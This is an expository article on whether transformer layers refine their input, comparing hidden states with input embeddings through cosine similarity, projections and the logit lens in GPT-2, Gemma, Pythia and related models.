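# Do transformer layers refine their input? Evidence from the similarity between hidden states and input embeddings

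## What does it mean to say that transformer layers refine a representation?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text. It gives each item in the sequence a vector (a list of numbers) and changes those vectors through many successive layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. The refinement view is that the layers improve one representation of the input step by step, instead of each computing a new one. Researchers often test this by measuring how closely the vector after each layer resembles the vector that entered the first layer. Whether that is a good test depends on what "refine" means, and the literature uses the word in several senses.

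### How a transformer changes its vectors

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary item. That row is the token's input embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer acts on it. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) reports that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and that each embedding in its largest version has 1,600 numbers. Embeddings in the original transformer had 512. The original transformer also added a vector to each embedding to mark the token's position, because nothing else in the design carries word order.

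Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the available tokens (only the current and earlier ones in a model that predicts the next token), then takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. This lets the vector for "bank" include information from "river" three words earlier. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies the 512 numbers by a matrix to get 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 512. Every layer has its own matrices.

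Neither part simply passes on its result. The model adds the result to the vector that came in, and this addition is the residual connection. Write h(l) for the hidden state, meaning the vector at one token position after layer l, and F for everything the layer computes:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

The added vector F(h(l)) is the layer's update. The notation is shorthand, because F differs from layer to layer and, through attention, also depends on the hidden states at other positions. Applying the equation at every layer gives a final hidden state equal to the input embedding plus the sum of all the updates, which is how *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the "residual stream". Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

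Normalisation complicates the sum a little. It rescales a vector so that its numbers have a standard spread, which keeps them from growing or shrinking out of range. Vaswani and colleagues normalise the running total after each addition, so the hidden state is no longer a plain sum. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls this post-layer normalisation. Most modern language models normalise only the copy of the vector that enters each part, not the running total. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call this newer arrangement "more unambiguously iterative", which seems right, since the equation above holds as written only in this arrangement.

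After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The original transformer and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the unembedding. Many other models use separate matrices.

### Where the refinement view came from

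The view is older than the transformer. In 2015 two designs, Highway networks and residual networks (ResNets), made it possible to train networks with dozens or hundreds of layers. ResNets use the addition described above. Highway networks use learned gates that set, for each feature, how much of the old value to copy and how much to replace.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed to results that did not fit the usual view of deep learning at the time. In that view, each layer builds a new representation out of the one below, with early layers detecting edges, the next ones shapes, and later ones objects. Deleting a layer should then severely disrupt the network, because the next layer receives a kind of input it was not trained on. In an older 15-layer network, deleting any one layer did raise the error on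 a ten-class image task to about 90%, the same as guessing. But deleting a layer barely affected ResNets and Highway networks. Another group had shuffled layers within a trained 110-layer ResNet and found that the error rose only gradually with the amount of shuffling.

Greff and colleagues proposed that layers in such networks work in groups called "stages". The first layer of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the following layers improve the estimate without changing what the features are, which they called preserving "feature identity". A new level of abstraction begins only with a new stage, which in a ResNet starts where the network changes the size of its vectors. If A(i) is the value towards which feature i is converging, and a(i,k) is its value after layer k of the stage, then the average of a(i,k) − A(i) over all inputs should be zero at every layer. Subtracting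 this condition for one layer from the condition for the next shows that the average update must also be zero.

They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from one block (a few layers with one residual connection around them) to the next. In the fourth stage, the early estimates were inaccurate.

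This evidence is suggestive but rather weak. The average would also be zero if a block replaced a feature with an unrelated one that had the same mean. The true A(i) is unknown, so the test presumably used the output of the stage's last block instead. A string of random steps would also get closer to its own endpoint, since each step leaves fewer steps to go. The deletion and shuffling results are stronger evidence, as are some pictures that Greff and colleagues reproduced of what one unit in a ResNet responds to. In the first block, the nine image patches that activated the unit most were three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights, which does look like one feature getting sharper.

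The same paper reports a language result that fits the refinement view less well. In a small word-prediction model, Greff and colleagues tried different kinds of layer between the part that reads characters and the part that tracks the sentence. With ordinary layers, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, so lower is better) was 92.6. Residual layers gave 91.3, hardly an improvement, and gated Highway layers gave 79.1. Greff and colleagues concluded that on this task some features need to be replaced drastically while others need to stay, and that plain addition handles this mixture poorly. The model had only a handful of these layers and was nothing like a transformer, but the result led even the first people to argue for refinement to accept that networks also do other things.

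### How the idea passed to transformers

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) took the idea most literally in *Universal Transformers*. They built a transformer that applies one block, with one set of weights, repeatedly, and they described each application as refining the representation at each position. An ordinary transformer has a stack of distinct layers, and its design doesn't require them all to do the same sort of job. Nostalgebraist nonetheless likened GPT-2 to the Universal Transformer, because a fair guess at the next token seemed to form somewhere in the middle of the network and improve in the later layers. Belrose and colleagues then borrowed the name "iterative inference" from the ResNet literature and described each layer as making an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token.

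By now the idea is common property. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, lists the "iterative inference hypothesis" as one of two standard accounts of what layers do, next to a "circuit hypothesis" on which individual components have specialised jobs along separate pathways. (Both could be true of one network.)

Greff and colleagues were talking about features, though, while Belrose and colleagues are talking about a prediction, and a network could improve its prediction at every layer while using quite different features to do it. Belrose and colleagues also don't divide the network into stages. In a ResNet, the vectors change size between stages, but a transformer keeps the same width from the embedding to the last layer, so the criterion of Greff and colleagues, read literally, would make the entire transformer a single stage. It seems more likely that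 if transformers have such groups of layers, the architecture doesn't mark their boundaries, and researchers have to find them by experiment.

*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea that if layers refine a shared state, running some of them again should refine it further. The experiment ran a chosen range of layers three times in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. Accuracy on a test of pronoun resolution fell below the normal 68.75% for every range tried. When the repeated states were averaged with the original one, the best range reached 69.53%. But that gain of 0.78 points is within the stated margin of 1.3 points, and the range was picked on that same test. Results on other tests were similarly modest for Gemma and mixed for Llama 3, a model from Meta. Random noise of the same size did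 not help, so the gains may be real. Lys and colleagues regard the outcome as support for refinement, but it seems to me that the failure of plain repetition counts against refinement at least as much as the small gains count for it.

The residual connection makes refinement easy but does not guarantee that a trained network does it. Some of the literature overlooks this. *LF²AR* (2025), for example, goes directly from the fact that layers add to the hidden state to the claim that each layer "incrementally refines a shared state". But an update can equal the negative of the old hidden state plus something entirely new, and then the sum contains only the new part. Greff and colleagues argued that this kind of cancellation is at least as hard for a network to learn as plain copying, so complete cancellation should be uncommon. Partial cancellation may well occur, since Elhage and colleagues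 saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information that earlier layers wrote.

### Three claims under one word

In its weakest sense, "refinement" means that each layer changes the hidden state only a little (the small-change claim). One reason to expect this, given by nostalgebraist, is that training usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours spreading a change over many layers. One step of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while ten steps of size 0.1 incur a total penalty of 0.1. The evidence so far is that the claim holds in some layers and fails in others. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) compared the length of each block's update with the length of the vector it acts on. In two of its four ResNets, the first block's update was up to twice as long as the incoming vector, and later updates were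 much smaller. For transformers, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) reports earlier observations that the last layers often barely update the hidden state.

The small-change claim predicts that neighbouring layers look alike, but it predicts little about similarity to the input, that is, how close a hidden state is in direction to the input embedding at the same position. This similarity can fall slowly or quickly even when every layer makes only a small change. Suppose that each of 30 layers turns the vector by 3 degrees. The vector ends at a right angle to where it began if all the layers turn it the same way, but ends back at the start if they alternate between opposite directions.

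Greff and colleagues made a stronger claim, that successive layers keep the meaning of the features. This predicts some stability within a group of layers that work on the same features, but it doesn't predict similarity to the input embedding. Even in the original proposal, the first layer of a stage was an exception, because it produced the rough estimate that the other layers improved. A transformer could use its first layer or two to convert embeddings into a different set of features, then refine those features in the remaining layers. Similarity to the input would then drop early, but the claim would still be true of nearly the whole network. Even within a group, hidden states don't have to stay highly similar, because a feature can keep its meaning while its value changes a great deal.

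The remaining claim, the falling-loss claim, is that each layer moves the hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and the model is trained to reduce it. Jastrzębski and colleagues formalized this claim. It implies nothing about how similar the hidden state is to the embedding, because a step that lowers the loss can move the hidden state away from the embedding or back towards it.

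A model that predicts the next token starts from the current token's embedding but usually has to predict a different token. If the embeddings are tied, the unembedding scores each vocabulary item by how well its embedding matches the final hidden state. A hidden state that never left the current token's embedding would therefore usually make the model predict the same token again, such as "Barack" after "Barack". A model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices could do better. Elhage and colleagues noted that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, can learn which token tends to follow which, so it could predict "Obama" after "Barack". But it would have no access to the rest of the sentence. To predict any better, a model needs layers that add something to the embedding.

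So the hidden state must move some way from the input, and a fall in similarity is not in itself evidence against refinement on any of the three readings. The argument does not establish how far the hidden state must move, or when. Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with early layers that mostly look like the input, late layers that mostly look like the output, and a switch somewhere in the middle.

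## How is a hidden state compared with the input embedding?

To see how far a hidden state moves from its input, and at which layers, researchers usually compare the directions of the two vectors. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Changing the length of either vector doesn't change the cosine.

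Measuring the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the input embedding makes sense only if both vectors use the same coordinates. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, give two reasons to expect this in a transformer: the vectors have the same width at every layer, and the residual connection carries the old vector forward without rotating it. They contrast cosine similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of inputs relate to one another at two different layers. If a layer applied the same rotation to all its inputs and turned each vector by 90 degrees, CKA would still be 1 because the relations among the inputs would not change, but the cosine between each vector and its rotated version would be 0.

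### The procedure and its variants

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Running a text of 512 tokens through it produces one vector per position before the first layer and after each layer, or 13 × 512 = 6,656 vectors. Researchers take the cosine between each vector and the input embedding at the same position, then average over the positions and normally over many texts. This gives one number per layer, which they usually plot against depth.

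The choice of text affects the comparison. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 sequences sampled from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) uses GPT-2 with a sequence of 512 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Commas and words like "the" get a lot of weight in an average over real text because they occur so often. With random tokens, rare tokens count as much as common ones, and the model has no sensible context to work with.

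Researchers can also choose what to count as the input. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Hugging Face's Transformers, a software library that many researchers use to run these models, stores the sum as the first hidden state (*Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*). If a researcher compares hidden states with this sum, the similarity curve starts at exactly 1. If they use the token's own row in the embedding table instead, the curve starts below 1, before any layer has acted. It would start at 0.71 if the token and position vectors were equally long and at right angles.

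For GPT-2, it matters whether the reference includes the position vector. Song and Zhong split every hidden state into an overall mean, a part that depends on position, a part that depends on the text, and a remainder. They then compared the strongest direction of variation in the positional part with the strongest in the whole. In GPT-2's first stored state the ratio was between 0.999 and 1.000, so the largest differences between these vectors come almost entirely from position. A curve measured against the sum of the word and position vectors therefore partly tracks what happens to the position vector, not just the word. In Llama 2 the ratio was between 0.03 and 0.04. Llama 2 handles position inside the attention part of each layer and adds no position vector at the start, so the two possible references are the same vector.

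Some models also rescale the embedding. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied it by the square root of its width, which is about 22.6 for a width of 512. Rescaling the reference doesn't change the cosine, but it does change the projection discussed below.

Averaging the vectors over tokens before taking the cosine can change the result completely. Suppose two tokens have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and after some layer their hidden states are (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each hidden state is at a right angle to its own embedding, so the average of the two cosines is 0. But the average embedding and the average hidden state are both (1, 0), so their cosine is 1. Averaging first removes the differences between tokens and leaves what they all share, which is not what the test is about, so taking the cosine for each token is better here. Jiang and colleagues also subtract the mean over all samples at each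 layer before they take per-sample cosines. This keeps a component common to all samples from raising the similarity (the tendency of vectors to share a direction is called anisotropy).

Some positions are also more informative than others. Jiang and colleagues measure only the position from which the model makes its prediction. In the image models they study, that position holds a "class token", which enters the first layer as the same learned vector for every image. Comparing later layers with each other at this position is reasonable, but comparing them with the input embedding would reveal nothing about the image.

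Song and Zhong drop the first token of each sequence as an artefact because it receives a large share of the model's attention whatever the text is. Dropping it hardly matters in an average of 512 per-token cosines, where moving one cosine from 0 to 1 shifts the average by 0.002, but in a ten-token sentence the same change shifts the average by 0.1. One unusual token can matter even in a long text if researchers average vectors or lengths instead. For example, if the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the other 511, it contributes 100 of the 611 units of total length, or 16%.

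### Does the software return the last state already normalised?

Most current models normalise the hidden state once more after the last layer, just before the unembedding. Hugging Face's GPT-2 code (version 3.1.0, cited above) stores the state that enters each layer, runs the last layer, applies this final normalisation, and only then stores the last state. The list for the 12-layer model therefore holds 12 vectors per position without the final normalisation (the input and the outputs of layers 1 to 11) and one with it. It doesn't include the output of layer 12 before that normalisation.

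Whether the last hidden state includes the final normalisation depends on the model and the library. Hugging Face's current documentation, *Model outputs*, warns that the last entry in the list of hidden states does not always match the final state the model returns separately, because some models process that state further. vLLM, a library for running language models at high speed, leaves the output normalisation out of its last-layer states, according to its manual page *Hidden State Extraction*. The software company Modular offers normalised and unnormalised states as separate options.

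The difference matters because normalisation can change a vector's direction. GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's numbers from each of them, divides by their spread, multiplies each number by its own learned factor, and adds a learned constant to each. Only the division always preserves the direction. For example, the cosine between the embedding (1, 0) and the hidden state (3, 1) is 0.95. If the learned factors are 1/3 for the first number and 1 for the second, multiplying by them changes the state to (1, 1) and lowers the cosine to 0.71, although no layer has added anything. Normalisation alone may therefore cause a sudden bend at the last point of a published curve.

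A simple check for GPT-2 is to multiply the last stored state by the unembedding. If the result equals the model's own next-token scores, the state was already normalised. The fix is to capture the last layer's output directly or leave out the last point.

### Why the cosine falls while the embedding is still there

Write e for the input embedding and u₁, u₂ and so on for the updates. Unless the model normalises the running total, the hidden state after layer l is their sum:

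h = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₗ

(If e is the token's own row and the model adds a position vector, that vector counts as one more update.) Taking the dot product with e on both sides gives

h · e = |e|² + (u₁ + … + uₗ) · e

and dividing by |h| × |e| gives

cos(h, e) = (|e| + component of the updates along e) / |h|

The "component along e" is the signed length of the updates' projection onto e. It is positive if the updates add to e and negative if they subtract from it. The cosine can fall because the numerator shrinks, which means the layers are removing the embedding, or because the denominator grows, which can happen while the embedding stays untouched. If all the updates are orthogonal to e, the numerator stays at |e| and the cosine is |e| / |h|.

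Suppose that e has length 1 and that three layers add updates of length 1, 2 and 4, all at right angles to e and to one another. By Pythagoras, the hidden state has length √2 = 1.41 after the first update, √6 = 2.45 after the second and √22 = 4.69 after the third. Its cosine with e is therefore 0.71, then 0.41, then 0.21. The sum still contains all of e, and subtracting the three updates would recover it exactly, so the falling cosine does not show that the network has discarded most of its input.

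Now suppose the third update also contains −e, which cancels the embedding, along with the same new part of length 4. The final hidden state has length √21 ≈ 4.58, almost the same as before, and its cosine with e is 0. Removing the embedding entirely therefore lowers the cosine by only 0.21, from 0.21 to 0, and this gap shrinks as the updates get longer.

Real models can have updates much longer than these. Song and Zhong found that the average length of GPT-2's vectors grew by a factor of 10.92 in the first layer alone. If the updates in that layer were at right angles to the input, the cosine after it would be roughly 1/10.92 = 0.09. Song and Zhong report that the cosine with layer 0 was close to 0, and they read this as a dramatic change in the first layer. The direction certainly changes dramatically. But the growth in length would bring the cosine close to 0 by itself, so the figure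 doesn't settle whether the layer removed anything. (The factor is a ratio of averages, so a few very long vectors may have inflated it.)

A second number separates the two cases. It is the projection of the hidden state on the embedding, measured in units of the embedding's own length:

projection = (h · e) / |e|² = 1 + (u₁ + … + uₗ) · e / |e|²

The projection equals 1 if the updates have on balance left the embedding's component unchanged, 0 if they have cancelled it, and 2 if they have doubled it. In the example, it stays at 1 after all three updates, and with the cancelling update it ends at 0. The cosine is the projection multiplied by |e| / |h|, so the cosine and the two lengths are enough to calculate the projection.

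Papers should report both the cosine and the projection, because very different states can have the same cosine. In the example, the embedding stayed intact, and the hidden state ended with a cosine of 0.21 and a projection of 1. A hidden state of length 1 that keeps only 21% of the embedding and has gained something new in place of the rest also has a cosine of 0.21, but its projection is 0.21.

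The projection has weaknesses too. It depends on scale, so the reference must be the vector that enters the first layer. The original transformer scales its embeddings, so using the unscaled row of the embedding table as the reference would give a projection of 22.6 before any layer had run. A final normalisation changes the projection even when it doesn't change the direction. The projection also measures only the net result, so it can be 1 even if one layer removes the embedding and a later layer writes it back.

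Lys and colleagues use a different projection, which measures progress from the current token to the next one. If f is the embedding of the next token, they compute the position of h along the line from e to f, scaled so that e is at 0 and f is at 1:

position = (h − e) · (f − e) / |f − e|²

A value of 0.5 does not always mean that a hidden state is halfway between the input and the output. If e and f have length 1 and are at right angles, a hidden state at a right angle to both also scores 0.5, although it resembles neither. Lys and colleagues also plot the hidden state's cosines with e and f, which distinguish the two cases. Both cosines are 0.71 at the midpoint and 0 for the unrelated state.

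### How low is chance?

A cosine of 0.05 between a hidden state and the input embedding e could reflect a trace of the input or just chance. If a vector's direction is chosen at random in d dimensions, its cosine with e has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. This is because, when the random vector has length 1 and one axis points along e, the cosine is the vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the coordinate itself averages 0.

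About 95% of cosines between random vectors in 768 dimensions thus lie between −0.07 and 0.07. An update unrelated to the embedding will almost always be nearly perpendicular to it, so the right angles in the worked example are less artificial than they may look.

By this standard, the final cosine of 0.21 in the example is far from chance, at nearly six standard deviations in 768 dimensions. But even when the embedding is fully intact, the cosine falls to one standard deviation once the hidden state is √d times as long as the embedding, which is about 28 times for 768 dimensions and 64 times for 4,096. Song and Zhong put the total growth in GPT-2 at a factor of 109.8 by the final layer. (They took their models from Hugging Face, and if they used its list of states unchanged, this figure describes a normalised vector.) With that much growth and perpendicular updates, the cosine would be 0.009,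 which is indistinguishable from 0 for a single token.

Switching to the projection doesn't help with a single token, because the noise grows along with the signal. A random vector 109.8 times as long as the embedding has a projection with a standard deviation of 109.8 × 0.036, or about 4, which is four times the difference between 0 and 1. Averaging over 10,000 independent tokens makes the standard deviation 100 times smaller, about 0.04 for the projection and 0.0004 for the cosine. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real gain is smaller, but averages over large samples can still reveal differences too small to detect in a single token.

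Because trained vectors don't point in random directions, a more realistic baseline is the cosine between each hidden state and the embedding of a different, randomly chosen token.

### Comparisons with the next layer and with the last one

Many papers that discuss refinement don't measure similarity to the input at all. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, study models that write text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. They report adjacent-layer similarity, the cosine between the hidden states before and after one layer. Jiang and colleagues concentrate on similarity to the final state, the cosine between each layer's hidden state and the last one. The original three-update example, without the cancellation, gives quite different numbers for each:

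| Hidden state | Similarity to the input | Projection on the input | Adjacent-layer similarity | Similarity to the final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 1 | 1 | – | 0.21 |
| After update 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| After update 2 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| After update 3 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

A hidden state's similarity to the input embedding measures how much of the hidden state's direction still comes from the token at that position.

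Adjacent-layer similarity measures how far a single layer turns the vector. It is the natural test of the claim that each layer makes only a small change, but it doesn't detect changes in length. An update equal to the hidden state doubles the vector's length and leaves the cosine at 1, whereas an equally long update at a right angle lowers the cosine to 0.71. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report the length of each update relative to the vector it acts on, which is 1 in both cases. When the update is at a right angle and has relative length r, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²), so such an update a third as long as the hidden state still leaves an adjacent-layer similarity of 0.95.

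Similarity to the final state shows how early the vector takes on its final direction. Even unrelated steps approach their own endpoint, so a steady rise in this similarity is not enough to show that the network is converging on an answer. The same objection applies to the ResNet test of Greff and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues derive such a rise from the assumption that training makes the network move its vectors along the shortest path from start to finish (a geodesic, in a space of probability distributions), but the last column of the table rises just as steadily with updates that have no target. Only the shape of the rise, or a comparison with updates in random directions, could count as evidence of convergence.

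## How similar do hidden states stay to the input embedding in next-token models?

Nostalgebraist expected GPT-2's hidden states to resemble the input in the early layers and the output in the late ones. To test this, *interpreting GPT* introduced the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state as if the network stopped there. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which shows which tokens the state most resembles at each layer.

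### GPT-2 leaves the input early

Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, the logit lens measures something close to the cosine with the input embedding. Nostalgebraist normalised each hidden state before applying the matrix, which gives every state the same length. In the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 numbers per vector, that length is √1,600 = 40. The score of a vocabulary item v is then

score(v) = 40 × |e(v)| × cos(h, e(v))

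where e(v) is the item's embedding and h is the hidden state after subtracting the average of its numbers. If a hidden state still pointed mostly along the current token's embedding, the current token would normally come out on top.

The input token was almost never the top token, even in the early layers. The top tokens there were sometimes nonsense and sometimes simple guesses about what comes next. After "model with 175", for example, an early guess was "million", which later changed to a comma (the text had "billion"). After "an aut", the guess changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive".

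Nostalgebraist also compared whole probability distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

This is 0 if P and Q are the same, and very large if Q gives a tiny probability to some token that is likely under P. With the final prediction as P and each layer's prediction as Q, the input looked completely different from every later state. After one layer of 48, the state already looked more like the final prediction than like the input, and the remaining layers changed it smoothly. Nostalgebraist concluded that the model immediately converts its input into something very different and then refines that, rather than keeping the input around.

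Two readers objected that this compares everything with the output, and that KL divergence is not a distance. A state can be far from the input on one measure and fairly near it on another. The post's addendum therefore uses the input as P instead. The values still jumped quickly after the first layer, but by far less. They all stayed below 30, whereas some in the original comparison had gone far above it.

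The measure itself partly caused the original jump. Put through the logit lens, the input embedding gives nearly all its probability to the current token, so any other final prediction is extremely far from it in KL divergence, whatever the layers do. However, the smaller jump doesn't show that the input survives. If P puts all its probability on one token, KL(P‖Q) is −ln Q(token). A layer that retained no information about the token and gave every vocabulary item the same probability would score ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8, well below 30.

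The ranks in the addendum are more informative. The current token's rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 vocabulary items, whereas a random item would rank about 25,000th on average. Some tokens ranked much higher. One test text contained "when people say plasma" twice. At the first "plasma", the token's own rank stayed strikingly high through the network. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", although the word reached the top rank only in the last few layers. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them.

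The other examples don't entirely fit that guess. "G" and "PT" were not well preserved in a passage about GPT-3, although the name was new there. Three commas in that passage had very different ranks in later layers despite having the same embedding, so the context must matter as well as the token. These few examples aren't enough to establish what determines how well a token is preserved.

The current token can rank high even if its embedding has a very low cosine with the hidden state. Suppose for simplicity that all embeddings have the same length and point in random directions. In 1,600 dimensions, the cosines between a hidden state and unrelated embeddings then have a standard deviation of 0.025. A cosine of only about 0.05 is enough to rank the current token 1,000th out of 50,257, and about 0.07 is enough to rank it 100th. An input that is "well preserved" in this sense could therefore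 be only slightly similar to the hidden state, but more similar than most other tokens.

### The cosine itself, and what might distort it

The near-zero cosines that Song and Zhong measured in the smallest GPT-2 fit these ranks rather well. As explained above, the 10.92-fold growth in length over the first layer would by itself bring the cosine down to about 0.09. In 768 dimensions, and under the same simplifying assumptions as before, a cosine of 0.09 would put the current token at a rank of about 300. (The ranks come from a larger GPT-2, so the match is only rough.)

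Song and Zhong normally drop the first token of the sequence, but they don't say whether they did so in the experiment on lengths. If they kept it, it could have inflated the growth figures, but its vector would have had to be extraordinarily long to produce the result alone. An average growth of 10.92 over 512 vectors of equal starting length means a total of 5,591 starting lengths. If the other 511 vectors had not grown at all, the first would have to account for the remaining 5,080. If the first vector were instead 100 times as long as each of the others after one layer, the others would still have grown by a factor of 9.2, and the cosine with untouched embeddings would only rise from 0.09 to 0.11.

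*OrthoRank* (2025) shows why it is still wise to leave the first token out. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the first token becomes a "sink" for attention at some early layer. From then on its direction barely changes, with cosines close to 1 between its states at different layers. The other tokens drift away from where they were at that layer, and by the end their cosines with it are low. An average over a short sentence would mix these two behaviours. (This comparison starts from the layer where the sink forms, so it does not show how far any of the tokens had already moved from their embeddings.)

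The position vectors are a more serious complication. Differences in position dominate the vectors that Song and Zhong use as their reference, and on ordinary web text they also dominate the following layers. Up to layer 8, the strongest direction of variation in the positional part is at least 97% as strong as the strongest direction in the full vectors, and this falls to 48% by layer 11. The differences between positions therefore persist even though the first layer turns the vectors nearly at right angles to their original direction.

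The first layer could lower the cosines in two ways. It might encode position in new directions, or it might add a large component shared by all the vectors, which would lower every cosine without changing the differences between the vectors. Song and Zhong take the low cosines as proof that residual connections can't explain why the positional pattern looks alike at every layer. That follows if the first layer created the pattern anew, but not if it only added a shared component to the old pattern.

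### Newer models: a later shift

The residual connection in a language model carries the current token forward, but the model is trained to predict the next token. Lys and colleagues worried that leftover input might interfere with the prediction, a problem they call "input-output leakage". They looked for the layer at which hidden states stop resembling the current token and start resembling the next one.

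They first applied the logit lens to the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. The table shows what the hidden states decoded to at four positions in the phrase "musical chord into the intensities of its".

| Layers | "musical" | "chord" | "the" | "intensities" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | the | intensities, myself |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | the | itself |
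| 10 | musical | chords | the | itself |
| 11–13 | musical | itself | various, WithMany, transfieras | itself |
| 14–17 | musical | itself | SequentialGroup, various, individual | itself |
| 18–20 | musical | into | individual | itself, of |
| 21–26 | instrument | into | various, frequency, frequencies | of |
| Next token in the text | chord | into | intensities | of |

This looks much more like the pattern nostalgebraist had expected than GPT-2 did. Input tokens can still be decoded for several layers and predictions appear near the end, but most positions go through an intermediate stage between the two. Lys and colleagues report that decoding gives nothing meaningful during this stage, and that its length varies a lot from token to token. "Musical" decodes to itself up to layer 20, while "intensities" is mostly gone by layer 7. Of the seven words in the passage, four still decode to themselves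 in layers 7 to 9, two in layer 10, and only "musical" from layer 11 on.

To look beyond one passage, Lys and colleagues counted how often the current token, or the next one, was among the five highest-scoring tokens at each layer in their 1,000 Wikitext sequences. They also plotted the cosines and the projection described above. They put the transition in Gemma-2-2B at around layer 17, about two thirds of the way through the model. The cosine and projection curves for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 had a broadly similar shape, but the transition came at different depths. The paper presents all of these results as curves and gives no cosine values in its text.

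Lys and colleagues infer that hidden states stay tied to the input token through a substantial part of the network before they shift toward the prediction. The worked example supports a weaker claim, because six of the seven positions had stopped decoding to their input by layer 11, well before the transition at layer 17. A crossing point shows only where the next token overtakes the current one. If both are weak there, the states around it may resemble neither. The projection is ambiguous in the same way.

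Another reason to be careful with the output half of these curves is that Lys and colleagues compare each state with the token that actually came next, but a model often predicts something else. In the passage above, "musical" ended at "instrument" and "the" ended at words like "frequency", which are reasonable guesses but not exact matches. A low match rate in the last layers can therefore reflect wrong predictions as much as leftover input.

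The late move towards the next token is what training should produce. Let w(v) be the row of the unembedding for token v, let p(v) be the probability that the model gives to v, and let h be the final, normalised state. The usual loss is −ln p(next token). A small step that lowers this loss moves h in the direction

w(next token) − Σ p(v) × w(v)

that is, towards the row of the correct token and away from the average row, weighted by the model's own probabilities. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) makes the same point by showing that this loss is a case of a contrastive loss, a kind of loss that pulls a vector towards one correct match and pushes it away from incorrect ones.

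However, the pull is towards a row of the unembedding matrix, which is also an input embedding only if the model ties the two matrices. Lys and colleagues describe their decoding as working over tied embeddings and say that many models have them, but don't say whether Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 do. If the matrices are separate, the final state could closely match the next token's unembedding row and still have a low cosine with that token's input embedding. The comparison with the current token's embedding doesn't have this problem, because that vector did enter the first layer.

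### Evidence from other models

The shift comes at different depths in other models. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) compared the layers of Pythia-12B, an openly released model with 36 layers. They ran it on 26,074 multiple-choice questions from two tests of general knowledge and kept the hidden state at the last token of each question. The layers fell into three groups by cosine similarity. Layers 1 to 3 were close to the token embeddings, layers 4 to 35 resembled one another but neither the input nor the output, and layer 36 was unlike the rest.

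Pythia's hidden states stop resembling the input later than GPT-2's but, relative to the model's depth, much earlier than Gemma's transition at layer 17. The two figures measure different things, though. Sawmya and colleagues mark where the states stop resembling the input, while Lys and colleagues mark where the next token overtakes the current one. Most words in the Gemma example stop decoding to themselves around layer 10 of 26, which is still later than the change in Pythia, but by much less.

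The group that consists only of layer 36 may be an artefact. Some software applies the final normalisation only to the last stored state, which would make the last layer look different from its neighbours even if it did nothing unusual. Sawmya and colleagues don't say whether their last state was normalised. They also found that some features from the earliest layers faded in the middle layers and partly came back at the end, and they suggest that the first and last layers both deal with details of particular tokens. This return may also be an artefact of normalisation if it comes mainly from the last state.

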